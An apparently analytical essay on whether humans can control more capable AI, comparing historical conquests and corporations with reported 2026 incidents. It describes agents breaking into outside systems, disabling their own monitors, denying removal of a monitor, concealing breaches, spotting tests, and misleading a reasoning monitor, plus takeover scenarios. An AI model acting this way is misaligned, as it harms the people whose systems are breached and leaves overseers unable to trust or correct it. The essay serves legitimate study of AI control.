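Civilian ministers control armies far stronger than themselves, but the ministers are roughly as clever as their generals. A highly capable AI might be far cleverer than its controllers. How much that would matter depends on how far intelligence, or better technique, helps someone gain power over the people in charge.

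### Bosses with smarter staff

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks a gap in intelligence would matter little for control. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match human intelligence in every domain. But according to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he thinks people wrongly equate intelligence with dominance. He argues that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, and that the urge to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence".

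According to *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’* (Shibu, 2025), he told an Nvidia conference that people will be the bosses of superintelligent AI and that he likes working with people smarter than himself.

He is right about offices. A hospital director may be unable to do any of the operations its surgeons perform, but the director controls the budget and can dismiss them. The surgeons use their skill on patients and rarely on the director.

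This arrangement works partly because of conditions that might not hold for an AI workforce. A firm has only a few brilliant employees, and their colleagues are clever enough to notice if one of them starts behaving oddly. The brilliant employees also need a salary and a place to work, and if they dislike the boss, resigning is easier than seizing the company. They have ordinary human motives too, such as wanting their colleagues' respect. In LeCun's future, everyone has a team of superintelligent assistants, so most of a firm's ability would belong to the staff whose loyalty is in question.

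LeCun expects developers to give AI the right motives, so that it will resemble what he calls, in a post reported by The Decoder, a "supersmart-but-non-dominating" employee. The good behaviour of human staff is little evidence that developers will succeed at this engineering task. If Soares is right that skill at long tasks brings a tendency to remove obstacles, an AI with no urge to dominate could still seek control because control helped it finish its work. LeCun also says, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), that skill in managing humans will matter less to a boss whose staff are AI systems. If managing AI is that different, centuries of managing people are weaker evidence of how it will go.

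Human subordinates have sometimes replaced their masters. The Merovingian kings of the Franks left more and more of their government to an official called the mayor of the palace, who came to command the army and hand out land. In 751 the mayor Pepin, whose family had held most of the real power for over sixty years, deposed the last of these kings and took the throne with the pope's approval. Pepin did not need to be a genius, because the kings had already handed over most of what they could have used to control him.

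### States and corporations as superhuman agents

Hinton is gloomier about what human experience shows. Fortune (2025) reports him saying that a smart AI agent would quickly develop two subgoals: staying alive and gaining more control. The only good model he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother, so he wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts.

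A baby cannot punish its mother or lock her in. Its crying works because she already cares, so this is a pure case of what Carlsmith calls motivation control. The control is also narrow, since the mother still decides where the family lives and when the baby goes to bed.

Hinton had made a similar remark about intelligence. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, answered that the remark is arguably wrong, because people already control nation states and large corporations. Bowkis counts these as autonomous agents with superhuman capabilities, because they combine the skills and knowledge of many people and can do things no individual could. They can do enormous damage, for example when a state starts a war of expansion, but people have mostly managed to direct them to humanity's benefit.

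This can work even when the corporation cheats, as Volkswagen did. Its engineers programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. In 2014 a few researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving two of its models on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen admitted the deception the next year, after American regulators refused to approve its new diesel models, and American courts later sent two of its employees to prison. The researchers could not have designed engines as well as the company did, but measuring the exhaust was much easier.

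Volkswagen had weaknesses that a single AI might not. A corporation can act only through people, and any of them may leak a plan, refuse to work on it or quit. Prosecutors can offer one employee a lighter sentence for giving evidence against the others. A corporation also can't act faster than its staff can read, meet and decide. It is far more capable than any one investigator, but its individual employees are not, so the approximate equality that Hart described still holds between the people on each side. Even though the law can exploit these weaknesses, its record with corporations is mixed.

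Bowkis also concedes that people have controlled these powerful bodies only by getting a similarly powerful body to reward or penalise them, as when the EU legislates against misinformation on social media, and that this has not always worked. Volkswagen is an example, because a few researchers caught the company but only governments could punish it.

Bowkis therefore suggests setting AIs against each other. In a method called *debate*, two similarly capable models argue opposite sides to convince a human judge. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than getting the judge to believe it, which would make honesty the winning strategy. Bowkis admits that people may be unable to judge a debate between very powerful models. The reply to Hinton thus refutes the claim that nothing controls a more capable agent, but people still need an ally roughly as capable as that agent, and they have to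 control the ally too.

### Keeping power away from capable systems

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this debate should compare power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. They argue that nobody can sensibly rank species and machines on one scale of intelligence. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

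On this view, people lose control in two steps. Increasing capability first gives an AI power, and the AI then uses that power against people's wishes. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on the AI's motives. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on preventing it. Organisations can give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor and audit it, install devices that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold, and make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor place less trust in having a human approve every action, because the human would either approve actions without scrutiny or make the system so slow that a less safe competitor would beat it.

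They also expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before giving it important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would be harder to screen out, but they regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AIs to help detect lies.

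In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so the AI cannot overcome them just by improving its own design. They say control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

People maintain those outside limits, however, and an AI might persuade them to lift one. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They fairly criticise tests in which subjects lose nothing by being persuaded, or lose only a £20 bonus that goes to charity. But someone who wants power can often get it by offering people what they already want. A general who wants his ruler's throne, for example, does not need to hear a superhuman argument to consider a deal.

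They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. Chess is an exception, because a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like that. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so such exceptions may be less rare than they expect.

Their distinction between intelligence and power is still useful because it directs attention to how an agent uses intelligence to gain power. But they exclude military AI from their analysis, and history's most dramatic examples of small groups gaining power involve armed force.

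### The conquest of Peru

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca town of Cajamarca in November 1532 with 168 men, about 60 of them on horseback. Atahualpa, who ruled the empire of perhaps ten million people, was camped nearby with tens of thousands of soldiers. He could have stopped the Spaniards in the mountain passes, but he let them come, apparently because so few men did not look dangerous.

Pizarro invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting in the town square. Atahualpa came with several thousand attendants, most of them lightly armed or unarmed. The Spaniards charged out of the surrounding buildings with horses, steel swords and a few guns. They killed many of the attendants and seized Atahualpa without losing a soldier.

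Atahualpa went on governing from captivity for eight months. His officials brought a roomful of gold and even more silver for his ransom, and his generals did not attack. Some American prison systems tell staff to ignore a hostage's orders, which prevents captors from using the hostage's authority in this way. The Incas had no such rule and would have struggled to adopt one, because all authority came from the emperor. Pizarro took the ransom, executed Atahualpa and soon put another member of the royal family on the throne.

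The Inca empire was already in trouble when Pizarro arrived. An epidemic, which many historians think was smallpox, had probably killed the previous emperor and his heir in the 1520s. Atahualpa had only just won the civil war that followed, against his half-brother Huáscar. Many of Huáscar's supporters welcomed the Spaniards. So did peoples the Incas had conquered, such as the Cañari and the Huanca, who supplied soldiers, porters and food.

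In 1536 the new emperor, Manco, rebelled and besieged about 190 Spaniards in Cuzco for most of a year. By then the Incas had learned to trap horsemen in ravines and roll boulders down on them, and they wiped out several relief columns. But the Spaniards in Cuzco held out with the help of native allies, and reinforcements came by sea. An independent Inca state survived in the forests of Vilcabamba until 1572.

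### A precedent for takeover?

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo treats this conquest as a precedent for an AI takeover, along with those of Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean. He argues against a simple model of conquest in which an AI that starts out in one laboratory with few resources needs godlike technology, because it has to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

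Kokotajlo notes that the conquistadors mostly fought with swords and that their guns took two minutes to reload. Some of the Spaniards in Mexico exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo describes a military takeover as a largely diplomatic process in which the conqueror defeats one rival, gains allies from the victory and uses them against the next.

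By a rough calculation, a force of 168 that doubled with every victory would exceed ten million after 16. If it had a 99% chance of winning each time, it would have an 85% chance of winning all 16. With a 90% chance each time, that falls to 19%, and with a 60% chance, to about 1 in 3,500. An agent can therefore start very small, but it needs a reliable advantage at every stage, and its opponents can stop it most easily at the beginning. Kokotajlo guesses that half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar.

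Critics reply that disease was the main cause of these conquests. Their argument is strong for Peru, where an epidemic probably led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. It is weaker for Portuguese success around the Indian Ocean, where people had long lived with the same infections, although Albuquerque mostly captured ports and did not take over whole empires. The two sides also disagree about how much an epidemic weakens a state. If the state weakens only in proportion to the number of deaths, Pizarro's 168 men still faced very long odds, but it may weaken far more if the deaths break the chain of command.

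The dispute matters less for control than it might seem, because whatever had weakened the empire, its people together could still have defeated 168 men. They did not act together because many had more immediate enemies than the Spaniards. Hart feared wrongdoers who were stronger than everyone willing to uphold the law. Pizarro only had to be stronger than those who opposed him at any one time, not all the people of Peru.

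The conquistadors were themselves agents of the Spanish king, Charles, who controlled them better than the Incas had. In 1542 Charles issued laws that limited the settlers' power over native labour. Pizarro's half-brother Gonzalo led a revolt, and his army killed the king's viceroy in battle in 1546. Charles sent a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, with hardly any troops but with authority to pardon rebels and withdraw the laws they hated most. Gonzalo's fleet changed sides, and in 1548 most of his army deserted him on the battlefield. The settlers could defeat any force that Spain was likely to send soon, but they wanted secure legal title to their estates, which only the king could give them. Charles regained their obedience partly by giving up some of his demands.

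### A company that outgrew its controllers

The English East India Company started with smaller ambitions. In 1600 Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a charter with a monopoly on English trade with Asia. The Company was a private firm, but it acquired public powers, including the right to make war. For a century and a half it mostly traded in India on terms local rulers allowed. When it went to war with the Mughal empire in the 1680s, the emperor Aurangzeb's forces overran much of Bombay and besieged its fort. The Company had to beg his pardon and pay a fine.

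By the 1750s the Mughal empire had broken into rival states. At Plassey in 1757, the Company's commander Robert Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against some 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. Clive had made a secret agreement with one of the ruler's generals, Mir Jafar, who kept his troops out of the battle and then became ruler. In 1765, after another Company victory, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It could now use those taxes to pay Indian soldiers. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000, and nobody in Bengal could punish it as Aurangzeb had.

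Directors and ministers in London also struggled to control the Company. A letter to India took about six months, so the directors might wait a year for a reply. Men who had made fortunes in India came home and bought seats in Parliament, where other members owned Company shares. Ministers got a chance to assert control in 1772, when the Company ran short of money after a famine in Bengal and asked for a loan. Over the next 86 years, Parliament gradually took away the Company's powers.

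| Year | What Parliament did | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Passed the Regulating Act, which set up a governor-general and council in Bengal and made the directors show ministers their letters from India | Its trade, territory and army |
| 1784 | Gave a government board the power to change the directors' orders | Its trade, army and most appointments |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly on trade with India | Its monopoly on trade with China, and the government of its territories |
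| 1833 | Ended its remaining trade | Administration under the board |
| 1853 | Took away the directors' power to choose civil servants | Day-to-day administration |
| 1858 | Transferred its territories and army to the Crown | Little except the payment of dividends, until 1874 |

The early reforms worked badly. Under the 1773 Act, the council could outvote the governor-general, Warren Hastings, and its members spent years fighting him. In 1783 the Commons passed a stronger bill, but the Company campaigned against it and George III persuaded the Lords to reject it. The 1784 Act condemned further conquest. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, conquered vast territories anyway, and London did not recall him until 1805. Britain kept most of the land. An agent has little reason to fear punishment for exceeding its orders when its controllers want to keep what it gained.

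In 1857 much of the East India Company's Bengal army rebelled, and British troops and loyal Indian regiments took more than a year to restore control. Parliament then ended the Company's rule. John Stuart Mill, one of its senior officials, drafted a petition in protest, but the Company did not use force to resist. It had never been able to defy Britain for long, because it depended on British officers, warships and credit. Its directors lived within reach of London's courts, and most of its British officials hoped to retire comfortably at home, so the Company's power in India was useful to them only if Britain let them enjoy the proceeds.

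Chin and colleagues observe that control is relative, so one group can control a situation while another has lost control of it. From London, the East India Company's history looks like a slow and expensive success. The people of Bengal paid the Company's taxes but had no vote in the Parliament that restrained it, and the transfer of power in 1858 did not return control to them.

### What gaps between humans can show

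Pizarro and Clive owed their conquests to better weapons or training, more experience of this sort of war, and divided opponents, not to greater intelligence. Pizarro could not read, and nothing suggests that Clive was cleverer than the bankers and generals he dealt with. These histories therefore show that people can lose control to an agent with only modest advantages, but not how much worse a large gap in intelligence would be. Famous conquests are also a biased sample, so we cannot use them to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

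Gaps in technique between humans tend to close. The Incas found ways of killing Spanish cavalry within about four years, though by then they had lost their capital. Japan had more warning, because its leaders already knew that Britain had defeated China when American warships arrived in 1853. Within a few decades Japan had built a modern army and navy, and it avoided conquest. People can copy a gun or learn a tactic, but they may have no comparable way to catch up with an AI that thinks better than they do, unless other AIs help them.

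Charles and the British Parliament brought powerful agents back under control because those agents wanted things that only their controllers could provide, such as legal title or a respectable retirement. An AI would be open to the same pressure only if it wanted or needed something that people could withhold.

In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one commenter suggested that the Incas lost because kidnapping an emperor at a meeting was outside their frame of reference. Another replied that the Incas understood deception well, but the Spaniards had more experience of first contact with unfamiliar peoples. Pizarro knew that Cortés had seized the Aztec emperor in a similar way 13 years earlier, and Atahualpa probably did not. A messenger from Mexico could have warned him. But if an AI devised a strategy that nobody had used before, its controllers would have no earlier victims to learn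 from.

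## AI agents: whether sanctions and mutual policing work on them

The Spanish settlers in Peru deserted their leader because only the king could give them secure title to their land. An AI agent has no estate, career or retirement to protect, so it is not obvious what its controllers could take from it. By late 2026 this was a practical question, because agents had broken into real companies' computers and switched off software that monitored them.

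### What a sanction could take away

Dismissing an employee for theft punishes them because they are still the same person next month, with rent to pay and a reputation that follows them. Many AI agents don't persist in this way. Someone starts a copy of a model, gives it a task and closes it when the task ends, perhaps before anyone discovers what it did. The next copy may know nothing about the offence.

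If an agent has only a 10% chance of still existing when the company imposes a penalty, the threat is as weak as a threat to punish one failed attempt in ten. An agent that will certainly be gone loses nothing from the penalty. An agent that cared about later copies of itself, or kept a memory and an account from one task to the next, would be easier to deter.

When developers penalise a model's behaviour in reinforcement learning, the penalty adjusts the model so that the behaviour becomes less likely, whether or not the model expected a penalty. This is closer to what Carlsmith calls motivation control, and is not deterrence in Becker's sense. It also does nothing about misbehaviour that the training process does not detect.

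Who can impose a sanction depends on where the agent is working. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes three settings. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can change or remove any of them. In a marketplace shared by several organisations, each has to rely on agreed rules. On the open internet there is no central authority. The framework also lists standards for identifying agents among the gaps in the infrastructure that controls depend on. Without such standards, a marketplace could expel an agent and then readmit it under another name.

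The law could instead punish the people behind an agent, if they could be identified. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and that somebody authorised it, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes a registry that ties each agent to an identified legal person, who would answer for it, and that allows the agent's authority to be revoked. Revocation would work rather like New York's threat to take away diplomats' number plates, because the agent would lose something it needed and could not issue to itself. Revocation would be effective only where other organisations refused to deal with unregistered agents.

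So far, responsibility has been hard to assign. Fourie (2026) observes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that nobody has ascribed the unauthorised actions in recent incidents to a particular company or developer. California is trying to change that by suing OpenAI. Its suit, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

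A lawsuit can deter a company, which has money and a reputation to lose. But it only gives the company a reason to control its AI agents, and the company still has to find a way to control them.

### Hidden breaches and self-written rules

In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that sanctions aimed at AI agents themselves would do much. Kolt considers disabling agents that break the law, barring them from certain activities, confiscating their assets, and modifying or destroying them. Developers may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them business. People may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are. Even a sanction that people could carry out might not deter an agent whose motives differ greatly from those of a person or corporation.

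Kolt also expects that a superintelligent agent might avoid obvious violations and commit ones that people cannot readily detect. Testing may not expose them, because current agents often recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests and sees no violation. If the agent behaves in tests as it does at work, the company can be about 95% confident that the true violation rate is below 0.3%. If the agent recognises 900 of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 100 are informative, and the company can be about 95% confident only that the rate is below 3%. The company can't tell which 100 tests the agent failed to recognise, or whether it recognised all 1,000.

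Agents may also influence the rules. Kolt imagines an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations and then benefits from them in its own transactions. A milder version has already happened. Anthropic's constitution, which guides how its Claude models behave, lists several of those models as authors alongside five employees, and the models often wrote the first draft. Kolt stresses that this involved no scheming, because Anthropic invited them to help. This is less worrying than an agent secretly editing its own rules, but people who want to use the constitution to limit Claude need to know which parts they would have written differently.

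If AI agents write, interpret and enforce the law, most will probably run on a handful of models, so an agent that drafts a statute and another that judges cases under it could share the same biases. Giving the two jobs to copies of one model is therefore a much weaker separation of duties than giving them to two people.

AI could help enforcers too. Kolt expects that agents working at superhuman speed might detect even minor breaches, and Nagin's review found that a higher chance of getting caught deters people better than a harsher sentence. But Kolt fears that such thorough enforcement would suppress civil disobedience and give great power to whoever controls the agents.

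### Giving agents duties, or something to lose

If threats are unreliable, developers could try to build agents that obey the law without being threatened. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, argues that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break important laws, even when the people they serve tell them to. It also argues that the law should place duties directly on the agents.

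Kolt connects this idea to Hart, who thought that people in a healthy legal system take an "internal point of view". They use rules to judge their own and other people's conduct, as well as to predict what will get them punished. An agent with this attitude would obey when nobody was watching, and it might respect the purpose of a law as well as its wording.

It is hard to know whether developers have built an agent that respects the law or one that merely passes the tests. The two can look the same, and agents have a record of finding shortcuts to good scores. Kolt reports that explicitly telling an agent to follow the relevant law can sometimes improve its compliance, but suspects that current methods will run into trouble with superhuman agents.

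Even sincere obedience may not be enough, because people wrote the law for people. Crimes often require a guilty mind, and negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done. Legislators could avoid some of this difficulty by asking whether an agent's act would be illegal if a human did it. But an agent could obey every law and still do harm. Kolt borrows Bruce Schneier's example of an AI that is given all the world's financial information and laws and told to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier expects it to find novel loopholes, some of which nobody would ever notice. This is the "nearest unblocked" problem, in which an agent barred from one strategy, here by law, finds a similar one that is still allowed.

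In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems basic private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts and own property. These rights would let an AI trade with people, which would give it a reason to keep the peace.

Legal rights could deter an AI by giving it something to lose, much as a good career deters an employee from theft. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of seizing resources worth 100 to it and loses nothing if it fails. The attempt has an expected value of 60. Now suppose the law lets it earn and keep 70 through honest work, but it would forfeit that 70 if it attempted the seizure. Compared with working, success would gain it 30 and failure would lose it 70. The attempt is then worth 18 − 28, or −10, relative to honest work, so the AI does better to work.

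This protection lasts only while the AI's chance of success stays below 70%, and the AI might use its earnings to improve that chance. At 75%, an attempt would be worth 5, so the AI would try. Kolt makes a similar objection based on the history of corporations. Legal recognition helped them gain enough power to shape the law for their own, sometimes antisocial, ends, and AI agents with broad rights could do the same.

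The proposal also assumes that an AI wants things that money can buy. An agent that cares only about finishing its current task would gain little from owning property, however generous the law was.

### What the agents of 2026 did

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company was testing the agents' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Some tried to hide what they had done, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026).

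OpenAI reported two smaller cases in October. One agent disabled automatic alerts to the company's security team while repairing a testing system. Another removed a monitor from a program, then told the user that it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

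The most detailed published analysis of agents' reasons for acting is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the exercises connected.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and it got into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped once it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems.

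Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote. It now faults the models for biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and for recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

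Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence to see what influenced the models. Stronger hints that the target was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 already believed its target was real, and clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most reruns.

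These experiments varied what the models knew about the target and their own authority, but not what they stood to lose, so we can't tell from them whether a threat would have worked. At least one model did respond to a lack of permission, which is closer to a scruple than to fear of punishment. The scruple was weak, though, because Opus 4.7 almost never checked whether it had permission.

Concealment is the best sign that an agent takes detection into account, and the evidence for it is mixed. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, in which testers at the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions. According to Fourie, the model tried to deceive a software maintainer and, when challenged, altered its earlier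 activity to look harmless. The OpenAI agent that denied removing a monitor may also have been hiding something, or may simply have misreported its work.

An agent may hide a breach to avoid a penalty or to keep its task from being interrupted. Deterrence is well suited only to the first case. In the second, a harsher penalty would do little to deter the agent, which would gain most from making sure that nobody could stop it.

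The incidents fit the second pattern better. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, and the models kept working for 10 to 34 hours. If an agent values only finishing and cannot finish within the rules, trying to break them and failing leaves it no worse off than obeying them, so even a small chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. Anthropic has since added a test exercise with no permitted solution.

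In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training probably explain the improvement. But the newer models took harmful action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better or worse against a real target.

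### Offline training and a fast halt

The laboratories have responded mainly by making breaches harder and changing how models behave. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, the first big change, which Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The following month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from research to public release. A central system at OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

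Training offline moves towards a one-way constraint. An agent with no connection cannot reach an outside company, while a deterred agent could still attack one but expects to lose by it. Writing more persuasively or planning better does not by itself give an agent a connection. The failure rate of offline training should therefore rise less as agents improve than that of a warning or a penalty, which makes it a better limit by the standard that defenders of the one-way constraint settled on.

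People still have to keep the connection closed, however. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Its first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. If runs were independent, another 100,000 runs at that rate would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one break-in. The runs are not fully independent, since four of the six attacked the same target, but a mistake that seems rare in one test can become likely over a research programme.

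Another weakness of a fast halt is that the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something orders it. In that time, 10,000 running copies would complete about 97 hours of work between them. Detection could take much longer. Anthropic discovered its four incidents only by searching transcripts afterwards, and the one from January 2026 did not come to light until August. Anthropic found that its new live monitors would reliably catch such behaviour. But an enforcer that can read an agent's arguments can also be misled by them. A separate monitor that reads the models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

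The halt itself needs to be out of the agent's reach, for the same reason that any means of recovery needed protection in Yudkowsky's examples. OpenAI does not claim to have proved that its safeguards meet this standard. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, treats a full safety case (a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough) as a goal. OpenAI doubts that developers can yet make one as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each increase in capability brings new complexity.

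Offline training also protects people only until the model is deployed. Customers want agents that can search the web, send messages and change files, and the UK testers gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Anthropic concludes that secure infrastructure will always be one of several necessary layers, and that Claude should behave well when the others fail. So in practice, both companies combine separation with attempts to improve the agents' motives.

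### Teams that leave safety to someone else

If agents watched one another, people would not have to notice every breach themselves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether agents do this without special arrangements. It compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with cost or popularity.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked from the records of 400 patients, and the researchers tested the program on 100 others, 28 of whom had sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Even a perfect program would have to treat 27 patients to reach 95%, which brings the average to $1,445, so the agents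 had to choose which goal to miss.

In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager divided it among eight coders who could not message one another. All members of a team ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated most versions about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

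That pattern did not hold on a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without promoting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. More capable models therefore do not always make worse teams, and a developer cannot use tests of one agent, or even of a team on another task, to predict how a team will behave.

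Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to one another. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and so to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover it, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. The next table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, averaged across models. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

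| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Gain left after allowing for these behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 12 points |

The manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. This worked well on average but unevenly across models. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, set out what a safe system had to do. It seems to have helped by making each agent more cautious, though it did not make them test more. Only the safety lead and the document together reliably brought teams back to the single agents' standard on the sepsis task. On the news task, the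 combination brought teams within a few points of that standard for every model except Opus 4.6.

Several more obvious remedies did not reliably improve the teams. These included having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system. The gain from the group chat was too uncertain to count on.

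The researchers found a similar pattern when agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead was enough to raise a team's ethical score above a single agent's. The gaps were smaller for most other models. All five models came from Anthropic, so teams of other developers' models may behave differently.

None of these agents was trying to break a rule, so the study does not test whether AI teams can restrain an agent determined to break one. It shows that agents may not police one another even when they share a goal and have no reason to ignore problems. Human colleagues do better in at least one respect, since their tips exposed many of the frauds in the ACFE survey.

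The five farmers kept order because anyone who failed to punish a thief became an offender too. The coders had no comparable reason to act on a problem outside their own part of the program. Developers could penalise agents that ignore problems, but a penalty does little to deter an agent that closes when its task ends, so they would have to train the model to act on such problems. Appointing a safety lead is easier, but it replaces mutual enforcement with a single enforcer, and somebody then has to check the lead.

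Agents can also cooperate against the rules. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by staff of two AI safety organisations, found that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated their attack over several days. Nobody had assigned them this work. The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, by contrast, neglected a shared safety goal while doing their assigned work. Copies of the same model might therefore be better at helping each other than at policing each other. A team of models from different developers should be safer, but each model would still need a reason to report the others.
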